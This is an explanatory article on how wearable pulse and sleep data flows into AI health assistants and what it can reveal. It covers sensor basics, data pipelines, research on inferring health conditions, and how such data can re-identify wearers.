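# How heart-rate, pulse and sleep data can expose and identify the users of AI health assistants

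## What do wearables record, and how does it reach an AI health assistant?

An AI health assistant is a chat program, built on a large language model, that answers questions about a person's body using that person's own records. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Samsung each had one running in the United States. Much of the data comes from wearables, the watches, rings and bands that log heart rate, pulse and sleep for months or years. These records are intimate because they cover illness, stress and what people do at night. They may also identify a person even with no name attached, because a pulse or sleep pattern comes from one particular body. The risk depends on exactly what the sensor recorded and who gets a copy.

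### From light to heartbeats to sleep stages

Most wearables measure the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG). A small lamp shines light into the skin, and a sensor beside it measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so slightly less returns when a heartbeat pushes extra blood into the vessels under the device. The pulse wave is the trace of these dips turned upside down. It rises steeply to a peak, then falls more slowly, often with a second bump on the way down. Its shape varies with the stiffness of the arteries, the place on the body and the tightness of the strap. The pulsing part is on the order of a hundredth of the returning light, so a shift of the wrist can obscure it.

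Software then filters out slow drift and fast noise, marks the same point on every pulse, such as the peak, and measures the time from each mark to the next. These times are the beat intervals. Heart rate, in beats per minute, is 60 divided by the average interval in seconds. Heart-rate variability (HRV) is how much the intervals vary. One common measure of it, RMSSD, is the square root of the mean squared difference between neighbouring intervals. For example, intervals of 1,000, 950 and 1,050 milliseconds average one second, so the heart rate is 60 beats per minute. The successive differences are −50 and +100 milliseconds, their squares average 6,250, and the RMSSD is about 79 milliseconds.

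HRV needs cleaner data than heart rate does. A single missed beat barely changes a one-minute average heart rate, but it creates a false interval of double length, which inflates the RMSSD. The sampling rate also affects HRV. Consumer devices take about 25 to a few hundred light readings a second, and designers prefer a low rate because the lamp drains the battery. At 25 readings a second, the readings are 40 milliseconds apart, so software has to interpolate between them to time beats precisely enough for HRV.

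Wearables also carry an accelerometer, a motion sensor that helps software separate pulse from movement. An arm swinging twice a second adds a rhythm of 120 a minute to the light signal, which software without motion data could easily mistake for a heartbeat. *Multi-site PPG* (Shao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured heart-rate errors in daily life. Twenty people, 19 of them women, wore a custom-built earring, ring, watch and necklace. Each device recorded green and infrared light and three axes of acceleration at 100 samples a second. A chest strap provided the true heart rate through an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The team tested 13 ways of estimating heart rate from 8-second windows of the green-light signal. The best was off by an average of 2.3 beats a minute at the earlobe, 5.1 at the finger and 8.4 at the wrist. Adding accelerometer data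 improved the estimates from the ring and watch but did little for the earring and necklace.

Eight beats is a large error, and a commercial watch may well do better than a prototype on a Velcro strap. Still, wrist data from a working day is much messier than a laboratory recording of someone sitting still. The participants took the devices off to sleep, so these figures leave out the hours when the wearer hardly moves and the signal is probably best.

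Wearables estimate sleep stages from other measurements. In a sleep laboratory, technicians label each 30-second stretch of the night using brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. A watch records none of these, so its software uses movement, heart rate, HRV and often breathing, which it detects from slight changes in the pulse wave. Long stillness suggests sleep, a slow and steady heartbeat suggests deep sleep, and a more irregular heartbeat in a motionless body suggests dreaming (REM) sleep. A model trained on data from people who wore a device in the laboratory uses these signals to estimate the stage of each stretch. The estimates depend on the software, so two companies can hold different stage records of the same night, and an update can change one company's estimates. Android Authority reported that new models had raised the accuracy of Google's sleep stages by 15%.

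### Raw waveforms, derived records and daily summaries

The raw waveform is the sensor signal before any of this processing. Anything computed from it is a derived record, and the coarsest of these is the daily summary. The raw waveform is much larger than the daily summary.

| Record | One eight-hour night | How far it usually travels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw PPG waveform | 2.9 million samples per colour of light, at 100 a second | Stays on the device or with its maker |
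| Beat intervals | About 28,800, at 60 beats a minute | Sometimes reaches health apps, often only in short stretches |
| Minute-by-minute heart rate and sleep stages | 480 heart-rate averages and 960 stage labels | Reaches health apps and whatever the user connects to them |
| Daily summary | A handful of numbers, such as hours slept, resting heart rate and average HRV | Reaches nearly everything |

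Consumer apps usually export derived records and summaries but not the PPG waveform. Apple Health and Google's Health Connect, the shared stores where other apps on a phone write their data, have standard entries for heart rate, HRV and sleep stages but none for raw PPG. But when someone takes an ECG on an Apple Watch by holding a finger to the crown for 30 seconds, Apple Health saves the waveform itself and includes it if the user exports all their Health data.

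### One night's data, from finger to chat log

Suppose a woman wears an Oura ring to bed, carries an iPhone and has connected ChatGPT to her health data. During the night, the ring records her pulse and stores the data in its small memory. In the morning, the Oura app on her phone collects the data over Bluetooth, and Oura's servers store it under her account, along with her email address.

The data then passes through a connector, software that carries records from one company's app to another's. On an iPhone, the connector is Apple Health. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), a help page, explains that Oura, WHOOP and Garmin data reach ChatGPT this way, and that some proprietary scores may not transfer. Apple Health keeps its copy on the phone. If the user also syncs it through iCloud, end-to-end encryption normally prevents Apple from reading it. Medical records instead go through b.well,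 a company that links hospital systems. OpenAI named b.well as its partner in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*.

ChatGPT syncs the categories of Apple Health data she has chosen to share, so OpenAI now has its own copy. When she asks why she is tired, the service can place part of that copy in the model's context, meaning everything a language model is given to read when it produces an answer. If an assistant's developer rents its model from another company, that company also receives the context. ChatGPT's reply, which probably includes last night's figures, is saved in her chat history and stays there even if she later disconnects Apple Health.

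ChatGPT's memory can hold another copy of some health information. When the memory setting is on, ChatGPT can save facts from one conversation for use in later ones. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is trying to sleep better because of an early work schedule. OpenAI creates these memories from conversations and never directly from the synced data, but this gives limited protection because the user and the model may mention details from that data when they discuss it.

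The service also keeps logs in addition to sensor readings. Google's *FAQs on privacy* list the data its health app collects, including IP addresses, device identifiers and, if the user permits it, location. This information ties an account to a device and a place.

### Three ways for the model to get at the record

The crudest design puts the user's whole data export into the model's context. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares a typical version of this design with others. Whatever the question, the model received 45 days of data with one row per device per day, covering steps, sleep, resting heart rate and heart-rate variability (HRV), plus every workout and a list of the connected devices.

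Tools are the main alternative. The model gets a set of functions and calls the ones it needs, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside data. In the same comparison, one function listed the devices, another returned daily values for any metric and any range of dates, and a third returned workouts with their titles and notes. To answer a question about last night, the model might fetch a single row, but it could also fetch six weeks, because its credential gives access to all of the data. Kodathala and colleagues use the term "over-exposure" for personal data in the context beyond what the question requires. Their own system is a stricter kind of tool. A model without access to the record turns the question into a structured query, ordinary code computes the answer, and a rule-based gate controls how much detail is released.

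In the remaining design, software computes a fixed set of statistics in advance and gives them to the model as text. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) places two well-known research systems, Health-LLM and PH-LLM, in this category. This design can keep the context small, but the statistics stay the same whatever the user asks. A weekly average of heart rate, for example, doesn't help answer a question about an irregular rhythm an hour ago. Products do not always fit one design. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT draws on "relevant" connected information, which suggests fetching on request, but "relevant" doesn't specify how many days of heart rate accompany a question about one night.

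### VitalAgent, a monitoring agent in detail

A monitoring agent reads a person's sensor data continuously, answers questions about it and can raise alerts without being asked. VitalAgent is a research prototype of such an agent for ECG and PPG data. Its memory holds the raw signal windows so far, a running summary of each window (heart rate, beat intervals, variability, signal quality, rhythm), and a record of past alerts with the reason for each. The language model works on this memory through 29 tools: 13 analyse signals, three handle the formats of particular datasets, six look up recordings and their details, five deal with alerts and patient context, and two search medical references.

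Suppose a user asks how often their heart was out of rhythm in the past hour. The model chooses tools, which run on the stored waveform and return numbers. A checking step then looks for failed calls or contradictory results. If there is a problem, the model plans again. Otherwise, it writes the answer.

Alerts follow a separate path. The system cuts the incoming signal into 10-second windows, and a conventional classifier called ECGFounder scores each one for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Three positive windows in a row (30 seconds) trigger an alert. In the version that relies on ECGFounder alone, each window must score at least 0.9. The system then holds back repeat alerts until the rhythm has been clear for 20 seconds. In one optional configuration, a language model also judges how urgent the event is. It can raise the urgency but cannot cancel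 an alert triggered by the fixed rule.

The language model receives heart rate, rhythm labels, the length of an episode and any known medical conditions, but never the waveform. It also handles record identifiers, which it needs to call the tools, and the lookup tools can return demographic details. Zhu and colleagues present this arrangement as good for privacy but concede that derived health information may still be sensitive. Keeping the waveform out of the model's context also doesn't reduce what the system as a whole stores. Its memory keeps windows of the waveform, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that one channel of ECG at 250 samples a second comes to about 43 megabytes a day.

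Zhu and colleagues tested the system by replaying 90.2 hours of old recordings from 69 people. ECGFounder alone classified 87% of windows correctly, but the system sent a new alert in only 12 of 47 episodes. In 21 of the others, it had detected the episode but an earlier alert was still open. Adding the language-model judge brought no clear net benefit. The tests do show that an agent can monitor every heartbeat without having a language model read each one. But they are weak evidence about all-day monitoring by PPG, because they used ECG, which a consumer watch records only when the wearer stops to take one.

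### The assistants in use in late 2026

Commercial assistants mostly work from derived records. ChatGPT Health opened to adult users in the United States on July 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). It can read the Apple Health categories that the user selects, such as sleep, activity and workouts, along with medical records and anything the user adds about medications or family history. OpenAI first kept health chats in a separate space, but early users had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, so connected data can now inform any chat, including one about where to eat. At launch, ChatGPT asked before using the data. Since September, new connections have defaulted to "Allow low-risk actions", which is one step more permissive than "Allow read actions". ChatGPT can also monitor Apple Health data and send an unprompted update when it detects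 a new trend.

ChatGPT Health had reached Android by late November (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). On Android, it reads from Health Connect. The same data can also feed Dots, OpenAI's proactive assistant (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*).

Google turned its Fitbit app into Google Health and gave it a Coach built on its Gemini models. The Coach has the broadest stated access of the group. Google says that when users switch it on, it gets access to "all health and activity data associated with your account". That data can come from any app or device that works with Health Connect or Apple Health. According to Google's entry for *Google Health* on the US Medicare website, the app also takes in medical records through b.well.

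Samsung's Health Assistant began as a US beta test in July. Samsung (2026) lists sleep, activity, nutrition, mindfulness and vital signs among the data it uses. The data comes from the user's Galaxy phone, watch or ring. The Star's *Samsung debuts AI-powered health assistant, joining packed market* (2026) reported that the tool can also use calendar events and travel schedules. These aren't health data, but they show where a person will be and often with whom.

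Apple Health matters here mainly because other companies' assistants read the data it stores. Boxall (2026) reports in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* that a new version of Apple Health was in beta in the autumn, and also mentions an AI Advisor from Oura.

### Three routes from a record to a name

Re-identification means linking a record to the person it describes after names and other direct identifiers have been removed. This can be done with pulse and sleep data in three ways, each with different requirements.

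Matching two recordings to the same person works like matching fingerprints. Someone who has a pulse recording from March with a woman's name on it could compare it with an unnamed one from October to see whether both are hers. This works only if some feature of the signal stays stable over those months and differs enough between people. The shape of the pulse wave is the natural candidate, so the raw waveform is the obvious data to use, though a habitual bedtime or resting heart rate might also work.

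Matching two records of the same period doesn't require the wearer's patterns to stay stable over time. Suppose an employer's wellness programme holds a woman's heart rate for last Tuesday under her name, and a research dataset holds her heart rate for the same day without it. The two series rise and fall together minute by minute, and a stranger's would not. Derived records such as these are enough for a match, and moving data from a ring to a chat log routinely creates such pairs. Nightly sleep summaries may also be enough. If bedtime falls within a two-hour window and sleep lasts six to nine hours, both recorded to the minute, a single night has 120 × 180, or 21,600, possible combinations. Real bedtimes cluster, so the true figure is lower, but each further night multiplies it. Rounding and differences between two companies' sleep software make matching harder.

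Traits inferred from a wearer's data can narrow down who the wearer is without a second recording, because each trait shrinks the pool of candidates. In an invented example, a record from a city of a million people suggests that the wearer is a woman (one in two), in a certain age band (one in ten), pregnant (one in fifty) and working nights (one in ten). That leaves 100 people. In practice such traits are correlated and some of the guesses will be wrong, so the pool's size and membership are uncertain. One more fact from outside the recording, such as a workplace, could reduce the pool to a single person, and an assistant's chat history or calendar is a likely place to find such a fact.

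## What can heart-rate, pulse and sleep records reveal about a person?

Attribute inference means deducing a fact about a person from data that does not state it. How well inferred traits narrow down a wearer's identity depends on how accurate the inferences are. Several weeks of wearable data are enough to infer a person's sex almost without error and their age to within about three years. The same data gives a real but unreliable indication of diabetes, depression or pregnancy. The evidence that a watch can detect how someone feels is much weaker.

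### From an embedding to a diagnosis

Most of the strong results since 2025 come from foundation models, which researchers train once on a huge unlabelled dataset and then reuse for many tasks. *WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google researchers built with two universities. They cut PPG and motion recordings from 324,000 people into 15-second stretches and trained a model to turn each stretch into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. The training pushes embeddings from the same person close together and embeddings from different people far apart, so it also trains the model to tell wearers apart. A second model takes a week of these embeddings in five-minute steps, along with the hour and day of the week, and learns by filling in parts of the week that the researchers have hidden.

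This training used no information about age or disease. That information came from 11,736 other people, who had answered a health questionnaire and worn a Fitbit for an average of 11.7 weeks. The team averaged each person's weekly embeddings and fitted a simple formula (a logistic regression) for each of 58 yes-or-no facts, fitting it on some people and testing it on others. The average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72 when the team used answers from about 1,000 people. A company that already holds the embeddings can therefore use one modest survey to infer a new fact about people years after it collected their data.

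The score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the condition above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A high score can mislead because many diseases become more common with age and weight. A model that only estimates someone's age will score well above 0.5 on heart disease, so the useful comparison is with a formula that uses only age, sex and body mass index (BMI).

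Smaller research groups can do this work too. *OpenMHC* (2026) offers qualified researchers more than 67 million hours of wearable data from 11,894 people, and up to 170 facts about their health, mood and habits. On this data, carefully tuned older methods such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, were highly competitive with foundation models.

### How much needs the raw waveform?

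Apple's researchers have the best evidence on what derived records reveal. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 15 million weeks of data from 162,000 participants in the Apple Heart and Movement Study, who share data from their own watches and phones. The model's inputs were hourly figures for 27 quantities that Apple Health stores, including heart rate, heart-rate variability, steps and walking speed. An assistant with full access to someone's Apple Health data could have the same figures, although a chat model reading them as text may do much worse than a model built for the purpose.

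The team compared this model with an earlier Apple model of the raw pulse waveform, and tested both on people whose data was not used in training. The simple baseline in the table uses weekly averages and spreads of the 27 quantities. When predicting anything other than age and sex, it also uses the person's age, sex and BMI.

| Inference | Simple baseline | Derived record | Raw pulse | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
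| Age (average error, years) | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Sex | 0.93 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Atrial fibrillation, ever diagnosed | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Sleep apnoea, ever diagnosed | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Diabetes, by blood test | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Depression, ever diagnosed | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Current smoker | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
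| Pregnant that week | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Respiratory infection around that week | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The derived record compares well with the waveform, and is slightly better for infection. One reason is that the watch records a detailed pulse waveform for this purpose only a few times a day, whereas the coarser hourly figures cover most of the week.

Cao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by computing their derived figures from the same signal that the waveform model used. Across all 58 facts, the derived figures averaged 0.73 and the waveform model 0.77, a smaller gap than one might expect after discarding nearly all the data. The derived figures also included some motion measures, such as arm tilt, that consumer apps don't export, so the figures available to an assistant would probably score a little lower.

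### Age, sex and body mass

These are the most secure inferences, but Apple's figures may overstate how well the derived record reveals age and sex. Some of its 27 quantities come from algorithms that already use the wearer's age and sex. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the two tests mainly as a check on the model. The raw pulse is not calculated using age or sex, and age estimates from it had a smaller error, so the general finding still seems sound.

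Body mass is where the waveform matters most. For obesity, meaning a BMI of 30 or more, Google's derived figures scored 0.82 and the full model 0.93. The likely reason is mechanical. Obesity goes with stiffer arteries, which change the shape of the pulse wave, and an average heart rate contains nothing about shape. (Apple's model can't settle this point, because weight and BMI are among its inputs.)

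A single night's recording is a much weaker basis for estimating age and sex, even with better sensors. SleepFM is a foundation model for polysomnography, the full overnight recording made in sleep laboratories. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) found that its age estimates were off by 7.3 years on average and that it scored 0.86 on predicting sex. Their patients ranged from small children to the very old, which makes age harder to estimate than in a study of adults.

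### Diagnoses and medicines

Atrial fibrillation shows why the comparison with age, sex and BMI matters. In Google's test, the full model scored 0.82 at identifying people who had ever been diagnosed with it, while age, sex and BMI alone scored 0.81, so months of pulse recordings added almost nothing. The derived heart-rate and motion figures scored 0.79. Apple's results are more favourable, with 0.85 for the derived record against a baseline of 0.80. Both studies tested for a past diagnosis. Detecting an episode as it happens depends on the irregular spacing of individual beats, which an hourly average removes, so a monitoring agent needs the waveform or at least the beat intervals.

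For sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night, Apple's derived record scored barely higher than the baseline (0.80 against 0.79). The clinical recording does far better, and Thapa and colleagues used it to separate moderate and severe cases from mild and absent ones with 87% accuracy. But the clinical recording includes data from breathing sensors, so it measures the disorder directly and not just its effect on the pulse.

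The diabetes results are stronger and rest on better labels. Erturk and colleagues had 17,984 laboratory measurements of HbA1c, a blood marker of average sugar levels over the past few months, from 9,847 people. Detection from the raw pulse scored 0.83, and detection from the derived record scored 0.77. Nightly summaries can do as well or better if they include temperature. *Sleep and temperature data from wearable devices support noninvasive detection of diabetes* (Viswanath, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) used 36 figures per night from Oura rings, covering heart rate, HRV, sleep and finger temperature. With 21 nights per person, its model scored 0.88 on a group in which nearly half the people had diabetes. In a more realistic group of 6,658 people, of whom 87 had diabetes, the score fell to 0.80.

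The more elaborate temperature figures accounted for about 0.07 of the AUROC, so an assistant that receives only heart-rate and sleep data should do worse. All the ring wearers with diabetes already knew they had it, and many presumably took medicine for it. The study therefore doesn't establish that a ring can detect diabetes in someone who hasn't been diagnosed, although the researchers have that use in mind.

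Smaller studies often look at an easier problem than a company would face. *Detection and Analysis of Circadian Biomarkers for Metabolic Syndrome Using Wearable Data* (Kim, Mun and Lee, 2025) used minute-level Fitbit records from 272 people. Of these, 88 had metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar, and the other 184 met none of its criteria. Real users also include many people with one or two of the risk factors, who are harder to classify.

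Depression scores were middling in both large studies. Apple's derived record scored 0.76 and Google's full model 0.77, compared with 0.66 for age, sex and BMI alone in Google's group. A medicine can be easier to detect than the illness it treats, so signs of a prescription may reveal a diagnosis the person never mentioned. For antidepressants, Google's scores were 0.61 from age, sex and BMI, 0.74 from derived figures and 0.82 from the full model, probably because some of these drugs alter the heartbeat. Detecting calcium-channel blockers, which lower blood pressure by relaxing the arteries, requires the waveform. Derived figures scored 0.69, slightly below age, sex and BMI, while the full model reached 0.80.

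Sleep records may reveal a person's risk of diseases they don't have yet. Thapa and colleagues trained SleepFM on 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people, then compared its predictions from one night's sleep with the later medical records of 5,019 test patients. SleepFM predicted 130 of 1,041 conditions over the following six years with an AUROC of at least 0.75. The figure was 0.87 for dementia and 0.93 for Parkinson's disease. Compared with predictions from age, sex, BMI and ethnicity alone, SleepFM did much better on neurological conditions (an average of 0.72 against 0.62) but only slightly better on cancers (0.76 against 0.73). When the team trained it on recordings from before 2020 and tested it on later ones, the AUROC for dementia was still 0.83.

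These results don't apply directly to watches. SleepFM's best signals for neurological and mental conditions were brain waves, which no mainstream watch records. Most of the patients in its data had also gone to a sleep clinic because a doctor suspected a problem, so they differ from people who buy a smart ring out of curiosity.

### Infection, pregnancy and alcohol

Temporary states are harder to test, because someone has to know when each one began. For infections, Erturk and colleagues relied on 9,689 reports of colds, flu, COVID-19 and pneumonia from 8,585 participants. They counted a week as an infection week if it fell between one week before a report and four weeks after. The derived record scored 0.75. That window includes the illness and much of the recovery, so the result is weak evidence that a watch can detect an infection before the wearer notices it.

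Pregnancy scored highest of the temporary states, at 0.92 with both kinds of record and 0.86 with the derived record alone. This is plausible, since pregnancy raises the resting heart rate and changes how people walk and exercise. But the test covered only 430 pregnancies, all of which ended in a birth, and counted every week from nine months before delivery to one month after. A late pregnancy is much easier to detect than an early one, and the single score covers both. The score therefore doesn't show that a company could learn of a pregnancy before the woman does, or recognise one that ended early.

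The combined model also scored lower on Black participants (0.71) than on white participants (0.93). The 0.71 is based on only about 50 weeks of pregnancy data, possibly from a handful of women, so the true score is very uncertain. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model on Black women.

These records can probably reveal where someone is in their menstrual cycle, since resting heart rate and skin temperature are usually slightly higher in its second half. Neither Apple's 57 tests nor Google's 58 included the menstrual cycle, so neither set provides a comparable score for it.

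The order of pulse readings over a week helps identify people who drink often. Google's questionnaire asked how often people had drunk alcohol in the past year. A model that averaged all the pulse stretches, ignoring when they occurred, scored 0.66 at identifying frequent drinkers. The full model, which follows the week hour by hour, scored 0.83, the largest such gain among the 58 facts. Derived figures gave a score of about 0.74, estimated from the published average for lifestyle questions. The model detects a drinking habit, but the test did not check whether it can tell if someone drank on a particular day.

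### Stress and emotion

Watches commonly display a stress score, and users will ask an assistant about it. The sensors detect arousal, in which the heart speeds up and the intervals between beats become more even. Fear, coffee, climbing stairs, a fever and good news all cause this.

Laboratory studies avoid this ambiguity by inducing stress at set times. In WESAD, a widely used public dataset, 15 people gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel, and at other times watched funny clips or sat quietly. Zhu and colleagues drew 350 of the 1,862 questions in their test of VitalAgent from this dataset, and took the correct answers to questions about stress from the laboratory schedule. A high score on these questions means that the system can tell a speech from a rest period, but it is little evidence that the system can recognize stress from an argument at home or a week of worry.

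In daily life, researchers have no schedule of when people are under stress, so they usually prompt them on their phones to say how stressed they feel. Detectors trained in the laboratory tend to match these answers much less well than they match the laboratory schedule. Some of the disagreement comes from detector errors, because people move about and their hearts respond to things other than stress. The answers also contribute, because people differ in what they call stress and may not notice it until later.

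Karimi, Reiazi and colleagues (2022) found no strong correlation between heart rate and physical activity in everyday smartwatch records (*Longitudinal Analysis of Heart Rate and Physical Activity Collected from Smartwatches*). The watches logged heart rate only once every half hour by default, which would weaken any correlation. Still, if activity that a watch measures directly explains so little of the heart rate, it is risky to attribute the rest to emotion.

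The evidence is stronger for long-term disorders. Google's full model scored 0.79 on identifying people with an anxiety diagnosis, compared with 0.68 for age, sex and BMI. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) also lists mood and anxiety among the earlier uses of another wearable model, which uses minute-by-minute Fitbit data. But a score for identifying people with an anxiety disorder is based on comparing people over many weeks, so it doesn't show that the same model can tell whether one of them was anxious at a particular moment.

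### Routines

Inferring a person's habits takes the least technology and has had the least formal testing. A sleep record lists when a person fell asleep and woke up. Anyone who reads a month of it can see a run of night shifts, and a sudden six-hour change in bedtime suggests a flight. Health Connect can also store the time-zone offset with each entry, which reveals the trip without any inference.

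The published work mostly describes groups. Karimi and colleagues collected data from 1,014 smartwatch users and found three common heart-rate patterns during sleep and two during the day. Users were less physically active at weekends and more active in summer. These findings show that routines are visible in ordinary watch data, but not how often someone could correctly identify a particular person's shift pattern or a night away from home.

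These records show a change much more reliably than they show its cause. Three weeks of broken sleep could mean a new baby, a new job, a bereavement or noisy neighbours. A night with no data could mean that the wearer slept elsewhere or that the battery ran out. An employer or spouse who reads the record may be far more confident in one explanation than the data justifies.

### Why months reveal more than a night

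A long record shows what is normal for its wearer. Suppose, with invented but realistic figures, that resting heart rates in the population have a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, and that one woman's nightly rate averages 58 with a standard deviation of only 2. A stranger would learn nothing from one night at 61, because that is an ordinary resting heart rate. Even someone who knew her average would learn little, because 61 is only one and a half of her own standard deviations above it.

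Suppose that she averages 61 for a whole week. If the nights vary independently, the standard deviation of a seven-night average is 2 divided by the square root of 7, or about 0.76. A rise of 3 beats is nearly four times that, so chance is a poor explanation, even though each reading would look unremarkable on a doctor's chart. Real nights aren't fully independent, since a cold or a heatwave affects several in a row, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation suggests. The cause is still unknown, because an infection, a pregnancy, a new medicine and a lapse in training can all raise the resting heart rate.

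Longer records also reveal more because averaging over many nights removes noise from measurements of stable traits, and because they can show patterns that a single night can't, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Viswanath and colleagues found that longer windows detected diabetes better, with 21 nights doing best. Taking the device off during the day hides rather little. When Cao and colleagues restricted their test to data from midnight to 6 a.m., the full model's average fell only from 0.77 to 0.74.

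The current scores may understate how much a long record can reveal. Apple's infection test assessed each week's embedding without comparing it with the same person's earlier weeks. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (2026) calls for developers to build models that reason over a person's whole history. A monitoring agent that stores months of data already has the data for this kind of analysis.

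### What a positive result is worth

Even a good test is usually wrong when it flags something rare. Imagine a test with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 90% of the people who have a condition, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who don't. Apply it to 1,000 people when 2% of them have the condition:

- Of the 20 people who have it, the test flags 18.
- Of the 980 who don't, it wrongly flags 98.
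- That makes 116 positive results, of which 18 are right, or about 15%.

In general, if *p* is the share of people with the condition, the share of positive results that are right is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Negative results are much safer. Of the 884 people whom the test clears, only two have the condition.

Most of the models above perform worse than this imaginary test. If the scores of people with and without a condition follow bell curves of equal width, 90% sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.965. Apple's pregnancy score of 0.92 corresponds to roughly 84% for each. Only about 1% of the weeks in that test were pregnancy weeks, so around 5% of the weeks flagged at that setting would be correct. A stricter threshold would raise that proportion but miss more pregnancies. Several flagged weeks in a row would be stronger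 evidence than one, but weaker than it seems, because whatever caused a false flag for a woman in one week will often cause another in the next.

When a condition is rare, accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how well a monitoring agent detects it. In the recordings that Zhu and colleagues replayed, only 1,787 of 32,475 ten-second windows contained atrial fibrillation. A program that never reported atrial fibrillation would be useless, but it would have been right about 94.5% of the time.

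The 2% in the example also depends on what else is known about the user. Someone who has just asked an assistant about morning sickness is much more likely to be pregnant than the average user, even before their heart rate is considered. The same raised heart rate, which is weak evidence on its own, can then be enough for a confident guess that they are pregnant.

Unreliable inferences can still do harm. In the example above, a company that acted on every positive result would treat 98 healthy people as ill, along with the 18 who were. If a manager passes a woman over for promotion because a wellness dashboard marked her as probably pregnant, she loses the promotion whether or not she is pregnant. A false alarm about her heart can cause weeks of worry and unnecessary tests, and a false all-clear can lead her to ignore a symptom. These errors are hard to correct because she may never learn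 that anyone made the guess. Partly for that reason, some laws protect inferred health facts as well as recorded ones.

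## Can a pulse signal identify its wearer?

A recognisable pulse would identify a wearer directly, whereas inferred traits only narrow down who it might be. When all the recordings come from one session, software can tell a few dozen people apart by their pulse waves, often identifying about nine in ten correctly. It makes several times as many errors on recordings made a day later. In a test over a 13-week university term, it identified the right student less than a fifth of the time.

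These results all come from the raw waveform, which usually stays on the device or with its maker. There is less evidence on plain heart-rate figures, which AI health assistants do receive.

### Why pulse waves differ

The heart, the arteries and the skin all shape the pulse wave. The force and speed with which the heart ejects blood affect how steeply the wave rises. Part of the wave then reflects from places where the arteries branch and narrow. Waves travel faster in stiff arteries, so the reflected part returns sooner and changes the second bump. The skin's thickness, pigment and small blood vessels affect how much light comes back and how large the pulse looks in each colour of light.

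Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios*, write the sensor's reading at any moment as roughly

*I* × [*s* × Φ(*m*, *p*) + *u* × *p*] + noise + a constant.

Here *I* is the brightness of the lamp, *p* is the change that the heartbeat and arteries produce, and *m* is everything else that varies, such as arm movements and a slipping strap. The factor *s* is the colour of the skin, and *u* is how strongly the pulse shows in each colour of light. The term *p* contains most of what distinguishes one person from another. Φ is an unspecified function that mixes movement with the pulse, so software can't simply subtract the movement.

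A person's pulse also changes. Exercise, cold hands and fever alter the wave, and ageing alters it slowly. Some people don't have one typical pulse shape. *CardioID* (2022) found that systems that store a single dominant shape for each person can fail completely for users whose pulse rarely takes that shape.

### From the light signal to a decision

In *Know Me by My Pulse*, Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a recognition system for a research smartwatch that takes 25 readings a second in each of four channels (two green, one red and one infrared). A filter first keeps only the changes that repeat between 0.5 and 12 times a second, which covers the heartbeat and the finer detail of the pulse wave. The software then cuts the signal into 4-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. Each window contains several heartbeats and 400 numbers, 100 from each channel. The software then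 rescales each window to a standard average and spread to remove differences in overall brightness.

Feature extraction reduces the window to the details that distinguish people. Older systems calculate features an engineer chose, such as the time from the foot of the wave to its peak. Newer systems, including this one, train a neural network to find useful features.

The system then has to check the window against the people enrolled in it. A classifier has one output for each enrolled person and picks the most likely. It can't identify anyone else, and adding a person usually means retraining it. Other systems measure the distance between two embeddings, which also works for people who weren't in the training data. *AccLock* (2026), which detects heartbeats with a motion sensor in an earphone, uses this method. A new user records six minutes of data, and the software averages the embeddings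 of its 4-second windows into one central point. It then accepts a new window as the user's if the distance between the window's embedding and that point is below a threshold.

The false acceptance rate is the share of other people's signals that the system accepts as the user's. The false rejection rate is the share of the user's own signals that it rejects. A stricter threshold for accepting a signal lowers the first rate and raises the second. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, so it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number. An equal error rate of 0% means the system makes no errors at that threshold, while 50% is no better than chance.

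*AccLock* sets its threshold at the equal-error point, where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, using a minute of other people's data for comparison. Other uses need different thresholds. A watch should rarely lock out its owner, while a search of a large database needs a very low false acceptance rate.

### The case that pulses identify people

Small studies have identified people from many of the signals that wearables record. A systematic review of work up to April 2022 included 72 studies, of which 17 used brain waves, 15 used movement sensors and eight used ECGs. In 53 of the 57 studies that reported it, the share of correct identifications was between 86% and 100%, sometimes from a few seconds of data. But only four of the 72 studies used PPG, the optical pulse signal, and 68 had fewer than 100 participants. Most recorded all their data in one session or left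 only short gaps between sessions. The review therefore provides good evidence that body signals differ between people, but little evidence that a pulse can identify someone months later.

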